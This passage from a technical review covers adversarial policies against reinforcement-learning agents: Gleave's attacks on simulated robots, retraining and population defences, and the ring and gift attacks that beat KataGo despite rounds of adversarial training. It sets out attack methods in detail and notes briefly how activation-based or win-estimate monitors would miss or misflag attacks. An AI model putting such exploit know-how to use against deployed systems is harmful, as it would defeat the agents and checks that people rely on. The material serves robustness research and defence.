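| Sumo Ants | the same, with four-legged robots | 4 |

Each player observes the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself or, as here, against older versions of its opponent. One might expect agents trained this way to be hard to exploit, because self-play resembles adversarial training and produced the Go programs that beat world champions.

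The attackers trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker from Bansal's project won 47% of its games and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the robots touching. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend never stood up either. Gleave and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each victim, which is reasonable when the aim is to find the worst case.

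In Sumo Humans a player that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. These figures also depend on a rule change. Bansal's group had scored a fall before contact as a draw, but Gleave's group counted it as a loss so that attacks without contact could win.

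### What makes the runner fall

Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" victim to test whether the adversary wins by getting in the way. It is the same network, but its input always shows the opponent in a typical starting position, wherever the opponent really is. The table shows how often the blocker wins in You Shall Not Pass.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
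| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

Masking hides the blocker from the runner but leaves the blocker's body in place. If the adversary had won by physically obstructing the runner, masking would not have helped, but the masked runner won 99% of its games. The adversary was therefore winning because its posture changed the inputs to the runner's network.

The table also shows that the game is not transitive, so the players cannot be ranked with each one reliably beating those below it. The adversarial blocker does much better than the ordinary one against a runner that can see and much worse against one that cannot. Sight helps the runner against the ordinary blocker but badly hurts it against the adversarial one. Gleave and colleagues therefore urge caution with self-play, which assumes that beating recent opponents means becoming stronger in general.

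Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner failed only because it had never seen a robot lying on the ground, in which case any strange opponent would confuse it. They used two opponents that were not trained to win, one that acted at random and one that exerted no force and collapsed. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not explain the adversary's success there. In Kick and Defend they won as many as 30% to 50%, so unfamiliarity, or the kicker's own poor shooting, may explain part of the adversary's success in that game.

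The victims' internal activations support the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues recorded each victim's activations over 20,000 steps against an ordinary opponent and fitted a probability model to them. Under this model, the activations caused by the adversary were the least likely. Those caused by a random opponent were only slightly more likely, yet that opponent almost never won. Unusual activations are therefore not enough to make the victim lose, and a monitor based only on them would raise many false alarms.

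The runner's failure is probably a quirk in most settings. A random opponent almost never causes it, and the masked runner, whose policy is nearly identical, can cope. You Shall Not Pass had only one published runner, so the most striking result concerns a single network. In sumo, which had three victims, the attack's success ranged from 45% to 88%.

### Whether more inputs make a victim weaker

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what the victim observes. The opponent's joints account for 24 numbers in the victim's observation in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. The attackers won far less often against ants, as the hypothesis predicts. However, an ant's four legs also make it harder to topple than a two-legged humanoid. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), who attacked the same victims in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, add that an ant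 can easily force a draw by jumping to the ground untouched.

Czempin and Gleave (2022) ran a cleaner test in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. One of their games, Simple Push, is played on a plane with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the target, and the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. The attack failed on the original game. They then let each player send the other a symbol at every step. The symbols affected neither movement nor reward, so an optimal player would ignore them. The attack succeeded with 50 or more possible symbols and failed with fewer than 25.

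The added input contained no information the victim needed, but the attacker could exploit it. Adding a sensor therefore gives an opponent another input it may learn to manipulate, even if the sensor improves ordinary performance.

### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to keep training the victim against the adversary that beat it. In You Shall Not Pass, training the runner this way cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A runner that faced one of the two opponents at random in each game did better, but the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

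Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they beat the original runner too. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner as it passed, whereas the first adversary had never touched it. Retraining seems to have removed the failure that depended on confusing the network but left one that depended on contact. The second failure seems closer to what might happen in deployment, where a person or object on the floor could also trip a robot.

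Each successful attack sets only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

Czempin and Gleave tried a broader defence by training a protagonist against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent received as many training steps as the protagonist, so training with $n$ opponents took $n+1$ times as many steps as self-play. The adversaries in Vinitsky's populations had instead shared a fixed number of training steps.

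The researchers measured the defence's success by training new attackers against each finished policy. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players score by hitting each other with a beam, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a victim that had trained by self-play for 25 million steps. They needed almost twice as many against a victim trained with 80 opponents. That victim's training took about two billion steps, but it added fewer than 15 million steps to the training the attackers needed.

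Population training also only delayed the attackers. When their training continued to 50 million steps, they beat the population-trained victims on average. Attackers of the self-play victims got worse after 20 million steps, so by the end self-play looked like the more robust method. Czempin and Gleave attribute this decline to unstable attacker training, and a real attacker could keep its best version from before it.

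In Simple Push, two opponents protected the aggressor as well as 16 did, and attackers had to train at least as long as the victim to outperform it. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and that Simple Push allows only a handful while Laser Tag allows more. If so, a designer cannot determine the right population size from the number of inputs.

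More elaborate populations have not solved the problem in fighting games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods on Street Fighter, including PSRO, which repeatedly adds a best response to a mixture of earlier policies, and League, which trains a large group of agents against one another. Both produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained on the single-player game, but a new PPO attacker eventually won more than half of its games against every policy. None had therefore reached a minimax solution, though a win rate just over one half would not show how far they were from one.

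Recent work on humanoid robots often tests trained robots against each other rather than against opponents trained specifically to beat them. *RoboStriker* (2026) trains humanoids to box through fictitious self-play, in which each fighter learns a best response to its opponent's average past behaviour. Each fighter chooses among codes for learned movements, because free control of the motors often makes the fighters fall and training collapse. Win rates are measured over 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts for each pairing of trained fighters. This makes the comparison very precise, but a fighter that beats every rival may still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, as Bansal's runner did.

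### Attackers with more information

A black-box attacker spends much of its training learning how the victim reacts. Bui and colleagues train an extra network, the imitator, to copy the victim's behaviour during the attack. At each step, the attacker receives the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action as an additional input. A refined version of the imitator is also trained to lower the attacker's reward, so that the attacker trains with predictions from a slightly stronger opponent.

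The table shows the percentage of 1,000 games that each attacker won outright against Bansal's victims. "Reward difference" is an earlier method that maximizes the attacker's reward minus the victim's.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Reward difference | Refined imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 67 |
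| Sumo Humans | 7 | 22 | 36 | 72 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The imitator helped most in Sumo Humans, where it raised the best earlier win rate from 36% to 72%. In Sumo Ants, every learned attacker won less often than the ordinary opponent, but those with an imitator avoided defeat in about 80% of games because they had learned to play for a draw. Such results also depend heavily on the training run. In the table, Gleave's method won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 86% for the best attacker in the original paper.

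Bui and colleagues then blinded the finished attackers by setting their observations of the victim to zero. In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, as expected for a player that has to intercept a runner. Gleave's attacker fell only from 56% to 48%, although it had no imitator to help it. Much of its success therefore came from a routine that did not depend on what the runner was doing. In Kick and Defend, each of the five attackers scored exactly the same blinded as sighted, which is unlikely over 1,000 random games unless the blinding had no effect.

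Retraining the victims against a mixture of the new adversary and the ordinary one raised the runner's win rate from 33% to 88% against the new adversary, and from 62% to 72% against the ordinary blocker. Unlike Gleave's retrained runner, this one did not get worse in ordinary games. But the 88% was measured against the same adversary the runner had trained with, so it does not show how the runner would do against an adversary newly trained to beat it.

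An attacker with access to the victim's network can observe it directly instead of imitating it. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman let attackers in a simulated football game observe the victim's action probabilities, its estimate of the expected return, its internal activations, or all of these. The victim's estimate is useful because, in a zero-sum game, its negative is roughly the attacker's expected return. Attackers that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker after 50 million.

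Few outsiders have white-box access to a system, but its developers do, and Casper and colleagues consider them the most realistic users of the method. A tester limited to a certain number of simulated games could find a weakness with a tenth of the experience otherwise needed. White-box access also helped in training. On the hopper and half-cheetah, protagonists trained against three white-box action adversaries had the best average score over 64 combinations of changed mass and friction. Each method's score came from the best 20 of its 40 agents, so it is a poor measure of how often training fails. A related paper, *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), applies white-box attacks to language models that generate text.

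An attacker can also focus on critical states, where a poor action by the victim does disproportionate damage. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies these states and uses a large language model to design the attacker's reward. The attacker sees both players' observations but can influence the victim only through its own actions.

### Attackers with partial control

An opponent that lies down in the middle of a race is easy to spot. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker that controls the opponent only part of the time. At each step, the attacker's action replaces the opponent's normal one with probability $\epsilon$, as in Tessler's replacement method, but the victim's own actions are unchanged.

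Liu and colleagues prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, such an attack changes the victim's expected return by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound is therefore uninformative once the attacker is in control more than 0.5% of the time. Their guarantee that the states of the game stay close to normal also becomes uninformative at about 1%.

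The evidence for stealth comes from experiments. In simulated sumo, Liu and colleagues compared an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.2$ to an unrestricted one with the same win rate, and the restricted attacker changed the victim's observations much less. This shows that a victim can lose to an opponent whose behaviour stays fairly close to normal. Such a failure is more likely to turn up in ordinary play than one caused by a robot contorted on the floor. Because they matched the win rates on purpose, the comparison does not show that 20% control is as powerful as full control.

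To defend against such attackers, Liu and colleagues let the attacker finish learning before each small step of the victim's learning, the same idea behind Zhang, Hu and Başar's procedure for linear systems. They prove that the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, approaches the lowest possible value. The proof covers games with finitely many states and policies with a separate probability for every action in every state, so it does not extend to neural networks.

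Finding a best response before each step takes a lot of compute. A version that needs less updates both players at once and gives the attacker a much higher learning rate. The proof requires learning rates proportional to $\delta^4$ for the attacker and $\delta^8$ for the victim, where $\delta$ is the tolerated error. With $\delta = 0.1$ and equal constants, the victim's rate is 10,000 times lower. In the sumo experiments, training oscillated with equal rates but settled quickly with separate rates. New attackers also did worse against victims trained at separate rates than against those trained by self-play, fictitious play or equal rates.

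### Teammates and bystanders

Minimizing the victim's reward makes sense when the opponent's goal is to make the victim lose. In a cooperative game, an adversary with that goal can refuse to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In their tests, the adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting nothing, however good the victim was.

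One approach requires the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy a partner might have. Suppose two teammates each score 1 if they both choose left or both choose right, and 0 if they differ. An adversary playing as one of them also has a third option that gives both −1. An unrestricted adversary always takes the third option, and the victim cannot prevent the loss. A rational adversary never takes it, because the third option is not a best response to any partner. It will choose right against a victim that always chooses left, and the victim can learn from this to choose left or right at random with equal probability, which guarantees it 0.5 on average.

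To enforce the rule, training adds a third agent, the manipulator. The adversary learns only to cooperate well with the manipulator, and the manipulator changes its behaviour so that the habits the adversary picks up will clash with the victim's. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, a policy trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the rational adversary. The policy had learned to work with a partner that moves clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary moved counterclockwise, so they blocked each other. A human cook might easily do the same, which makes this failure much more representative than the fallen blocker.

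Even a rational attack can miss a weakness. In a coin-collecting game, a victim trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against one rational attacker. It scored 0.16 against another, which looked for partners that a different agent could play well with but the victim could not. A victim trained with one of the new methods scored 0.84 and 0.85 against the two attackers.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack on teams of cooperating agents. Teammates can learn to compensate when only one agent is attacked, so the Wolfpack attack hits one agent and then the teammates that respond. The paper also uses these attacks to train more resilient teams.

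In traffic, the attacker may be a bystander rather than an opponent or a teammate. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers that take no part in the victims' task. The attackers do not know the victims' rewards, so Peng and colleagues reward them for damage to the victims and for delays to the victims' task. A network estimates this reward at each step from what the attackers can see, and learns from the result at the end of each episode. The table shows how often the victims succeeded in four battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and two driving simulations.

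| Scenario | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

The highway scenario had as many adversarial cars as victims, and a reward for delay encouraged the adversaries to get in the way. Three cooperating cars may be able to block a road so that no driver could get past, and the success rates do not separate such cases from the victims' mistakes. ARC, an earlier driving method, addressed this by limiting its adversarial vehicles to collisions that the victim could have prevented. According to Czempin and Gleave, driving policies trained by imitation were still vulnerable.

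Retraining is also the usual remedy in driving. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car first learns to drive among vehicles that follow fixed rules. The surrounding vehicles then learn to make it fail, and finally a car trains among those adversarial vehicles. The final evaluation uses the same adversarial vehicles. Gleave's retrained runner also did well against the adversary it had trained with, but it lost to the next one.

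## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and the defences tried

The simulated robots that Gleave's group attacked were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses may only have reflected unfinished training. Go programs are a harder target because the best of them beat any professional player and trained through millions of games of self-play, which should already have exposed easy exploits.

### Groups, rings and search

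Two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points of a grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points that touch a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

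Suppose White's stones form a closed ring around a few black stones, and other black stones surround the ring. White can save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which is usually easy because they have few liberties. If White plays elsewhere for too long, Black fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole ring, which can decide the game.

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks described here took place. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. One visit follows a line of moves from the current position and adds one new position at the end, which the network evaluates. Along the way, the search picks the move $c$ with the highest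 value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, \hat\pi(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate over the positions explored after that move, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for it, $S$ is the number of visits so far, $S(c)$ is how many of them went to that move, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and there are two candidate moves. Move A has an average value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.5. Move B has a value of 0.4 after one visit and a probability of 0.01. If A receives all the other visits, B gets its second visit only after about 1,800. When the network gives the right move a low probability and a low value, more search corrects the error, but slowly.

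### An attacker trained against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the strongest KataGo network of 2022. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. In training, it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, although anyone who downloads the program can.

The adversary's network began with random weights, so at first it would have lost every game against the full-strength KataGo. Two things made learning possible. First, KataGo's training method also trains a network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end, and the network can learn these from lost games. Second, the adversary started against an early, weaker KataGo network and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Later stages of training also increased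 KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. Wang and colleagues changed the adversary's search to sample KataGo's replies from KataGo's network instead. Suppose a trap fails against the correct reply, but KataGo's network chooses a losing reply 90% of the time. A search that predicts good replies would reject the trap, while the modified search would give it a 90% chance of success. This prediction doesn't account for KataGo's own search. Another version simulates that search too, which multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits.

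The first successful attack exploited the end of the game. The scoring rules for computer Go treat stones as alive even when human players would agree they are dead. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory, which stopped that territory from counting. KataGo passed anyway, and the adversary then passed and won on points. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days on a V100 chip, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After a few lines of code were added to stop KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

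Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the version with this fix. It gets KataGo to build a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, and then captures the ring. The adversary won using 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search, with the passing fix | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, with the passing fix | 1,052 | 95.7% |
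| 4,096, without the fix | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, without the fix | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, without the fix | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move plays much better than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

Wang and colleagues show that their adversary does not beat KataGo simply by being better at Go. It was trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. These results are a clear exception to an earlier theory that real games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so that strong players can be ranked reliably.

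For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the ring of stones was captured. A monitor based on this estimate would therefore detect the attack too late.

### Other programs and a human player

Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but any win is surprising for a player that loses to amateurs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent.

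Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help by studying the adversary's games. On the public server KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players later used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

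The adversary's network had learned to steer KataGo in particular, and most of this skill was useless against other programs. Pelrine instead took the general idea from the game records and adapted it to each opponent. An attacker can thus develop an exploit on a freely downloadable program and use it against a closed one.

KataGo's developer, who writes online as lightvector, knew of the weakness before the attack. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalls that when the weakness was first found, around 2020 or 2021, he tested Leela Zero and ELF and found that they had it too. According to Wang and colleagues, however, nobody was known to have exploited it to win games. Years of public use had exposed the weakness, but the trained adversary showed how much harm an opponent could do with it.

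An attack that beats one KataGo network does not always beat others from different stages of training. An adversary trained against one early network did badly against later ones. The attack on the final network did not work against that early one, but it did transfer to a network from about a quarter of the way through training.

### Three definitions of robustness

Limiting the size of a disturbance makes little sense in Go, where any legal move is allowed. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes three other definitions of robustness.

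A program is not human-robust if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who would, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. KataGo clearly fails this test, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the few stones inside the ring and win. Requiring the better choice to be deliberate excludes lucky guesses and beginners who happen to block a trap by capturing stones that were already lost.

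Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the program in at least a given share of games, when the adversary uses no more compute per move than the program. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack shows only that this amount is no larger than what the attack used. The compute used to train the program is also an upper limit, because repeating that training would produce an equal player, which wins half the games. An attacker who can copy the weights gets an equal player without any training, so the measure is only useful when the weights are out of reach.

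Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a Go program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program's results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

### Training on ring positions

In December 2022, after the first version of the attack appeared, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. He later added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

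Tseng and colleagues attacked networks that had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. Fine-tuning raised the old adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. The 92% figure probably comes from games in which KataGo searched relatively little, since at 4,096 visits the fine-tuned adversaries won 65% of their games against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network.

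Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that did not yet use rings, hoping to find a different attack, and they found one. In the "gift" attack, KataGo makes a needless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back immediately, but here the superko rule forbids it because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. A group of the adversary's stones that had been dead therefore comes back to life. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues regard as superhuman. Against deeper search, it worked less well than the ring attacks.

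In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the newest ring attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues responded with an adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

The table collects the main results. The attacker's compute includes that of any earlier adversary it started from.

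| Victim | Victim's visits | Attack | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | original ring | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | fine-tuned ring | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | fine-tuned ring | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | larger ring | 9% | 56% |
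| After nine rounds | 512 | new ring variant | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | final round's adversary | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | fine-tuned ring | 467% | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues count more training compute for the 2022 network than Wang's group did, so they put the original attack's compute at 10% of the network's instead of 14%. The May 2024 network lost more often than the December 2023 network although it had trained longer, so the December network's lower loss rate may only mean that its attacker was weaker.

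These percentages greatly overstate the compute needed by an attacker who already has a working adversary. The adversary with the larger ring took 3,671 GPU-days to train, but 3,378 of them went into the earlier adversary from which it started, so breaking the new network took 293 more. KataGo's training between December 2023 and May 2024 took about 8,000 GPU-days, though most of this was ordinary self-play to make the program stronger.

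### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer could only add attacks he knew of. Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting from the 2022 network and its original adversary. In each round, the victim trained until its win rate stopped improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest in self-play. KataGo's developer had started with a share of 0.08%. The adversary then trained against the new victim until it won most games or used up its compute budget.

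Over the nine rounds, victims with 256 visits soon won more than 95% of their games against the latest adversary in their training, and they also beat the older ones. But they seldom won every game, although the adversaries played badly. The training also did not protect them against the next adversary. The last adversary beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and in 42% at 65,536.

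Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary, but only against the final victim and not the intermediate ones. Its training used less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the victim. It won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits and 4% when the victim used 4,096. It used another ring attack, this time with a long ring and many stones that KataGo could capture on the next move.

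The two attackers show what inference-compute robustness measures. According to KataGo's training site, each doubling of speed may be worth 150 to 250 Elo, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits is four doublings, which should cut an ordinary opponent's win rate from 59% to about 4% at most, but the last adversary still won 42%. The estimate is rough, because a doubling is probably worth less when the search is already deep, but that can't explain such a large gap. The separate attacker lost strength about as fast as an ordinary opponent would, or faster.

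The nine rounds of this defence also made the victim weaker at ordinary Go. At equal search, the original 2022 network beat the final victim in 66% of games. Over those rounds, the adversaries used 18 times as much compute as the victims. Tseng and colleagues therefore see the search for new attacks as the bottleneck, and suggest finding attacks with less compute so that a victim can train on many more.

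### A different kind of network

Every program known to be vulnerable to the ring attack probably used a convolutional network, but two of them are closed-source, so outsiders can't check. In such a network, each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about one end of a large group reaches the other end only after many layers. KataGo's developer suggested that these networks learn a local rule for whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails for larger groups.

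To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in a single layer. They trained it only on its own self-play games, which took 563 GPU-days. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

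The transformer was also vulnerable. A fine-tuned ring adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged ring positions on an 11-by-11 board, where distance should matter less.

The attack on the transformer shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness, but it is poor evidence of how much compute such an attack needs. The adversary's total compute was more than four times the victim's, mostly because it included the original attack on KataGo. The fine-tuning alone took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the compute used to train the transformer. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a larger transformer with as much training as KataGo would resist better.

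*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and tests it against the ring adversary. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet was more robust on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

### A weakness that ordinary games do not expose

The ring weakness is a fault in playing real Go, because every move the adversary makes is legal. Several independently trained programs share it, and a person can exploit it in all of them. It resembles a quirk in that it hardly ever arises by accident. KataGo beat professionals for years without losing this way, and random opponents would almost never produce the necessary position.

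The passing attack is closer to an ordinary quirk than the ring attack is. It worked when the program played without search, but it depended on how the program handled the last moves under one scoring rule, and a simple fix removed it. No such fix exists for the ring attack, because the program has to judge the fight correctly, and rings vary in size, in the shape of the stones inside and in what lies outside. To a human these differences barely affect the right move, but the networks do not seem to generalise from one variant to the next.

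The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possible explanations for such a failure. KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two errors that some adversarial training could correct. Or it might have so many errors that someone can always train a new adversary to exploit another one. The later experiments fit the second explanation better, at least for rings. However, nobody has tried a defence on a much larger scale, and attacks on the defended networks required more compute per percentage point of win rate.

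Convolution has been excluded as the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues conjecture that self-play is a likely one, though they also mention deep learning in general. A program that only plays an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may explore too little. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither learns to defend one, and the program settles on a way of judging groups that works in every game it plays against itself.

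The conjecture explains why the weakness existed, but does not explain well why the weakness survived training that included plenty of rings, where a lack of exploration was no longer the problem. A direct test would be to train a strong Go program by some other method and attack it in the same way. Tseng and colleagues propose methods that look for new strategies, such as PSRO, or DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego. PSRO did not protect the Street Fighter policies from a newly trained attacker, though that result may not hold in Go.

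Another suggested defence is to let the victim keep learning while attackers search for exploits. All the attacks here rely on a victim that stays the same for millions of training games. A program that changed in response to its losses would be harder to study, but it might forget old defences or learn bad habits from opponents trying to mislead it.

### Go programs in 2026

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in July 2026. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He chose it because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead, and in the deciding game he concentrated on territory.

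The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo, while Pelrine, an expert using the ring attack, had beaten it after giving it nine stones. The matches were three years apart and used different networks, so the results do not measure how large an advantage the attack gives today. They do show that a program's strength in normal games is a poor guide to its worst-case performance.

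KataGo has changed considerably since Tseng's experiments. According to its training site, it moved to a larger network for self-play in April 2026, and the first transformers joined the main training run in August. A transformer is now the strongest network on the site, although the developers think that training problems still hold the transformers back. The site doesn't mention any test of them against ring attacks. The 2024 experiment is a reason not to assume that the change of architecture solved the problem, although these transformers are stronger and were trained on far more data. The site's ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks. The games include a variety of networks so that a single odd match-up does not distort the ranking, but none of the opponents trained specifically to beat the network it faced.

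## How likely the failures found are

Gusts of wind and sensor errors come by chance, so a failure they could cause matters only if it is likely enough. This differs from Go, where an opponent can set up a ring position on purpose. An adversary rewarded only for failure gives no information about likelihood, because it earns the same reward for a fall caused by an everyday gust as for one caused by a run of gusts that would not occur in a thousand years. A hard budget excludes the largest disturbances but does not rank the rest by likelihood.

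### Sixteen pushes

Suppose sixteen random pushes hit a robot, some forward and some backward, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The robot falls if the pushes add up to $8\sigma$ or more. An adversary can choose every push, up to $2\sigma$, and gets a higher reward for reaching that total sooner. It therefore pushes with $2\sigma$ four times and then stops.

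The likelihood of a sequence of pushes $x_1, \dots, x_{16}$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{x_1^2 + \dots + x_{16}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The exponent for the adversary's sequence is −8. The most likely sequence that ends in a fall spreads the same total evenly over sixteen pushes of $0.5\sigma$. Its exponent is −2, so it is $e^6$, or about 400, times as likely as the adversary's. An adversary that gains nothing by causing the fall sooner could choose a sequence far less likely than either. Sixteen pushes of $2\sigma$ also topple the robot and earn the same reward for failure, but their exponent is −32.

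The two kinds of attack would lead an engineer to make different repairs. Four hard shoves suggest that the robot needs to recover from blows, while the even sequence shows that a mild, steady push can topple it.

### Rewarding likely disturbances

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, changed the adversary's reward so that it looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure. Their goal is

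$$\max_{x_0, x_1, \dots} \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the last state being a failure}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability density in state $s_t$ according to a disturbance model, which the designer builds from data or expert knowledge. The reward that pursues this goal has three parts:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the episode ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

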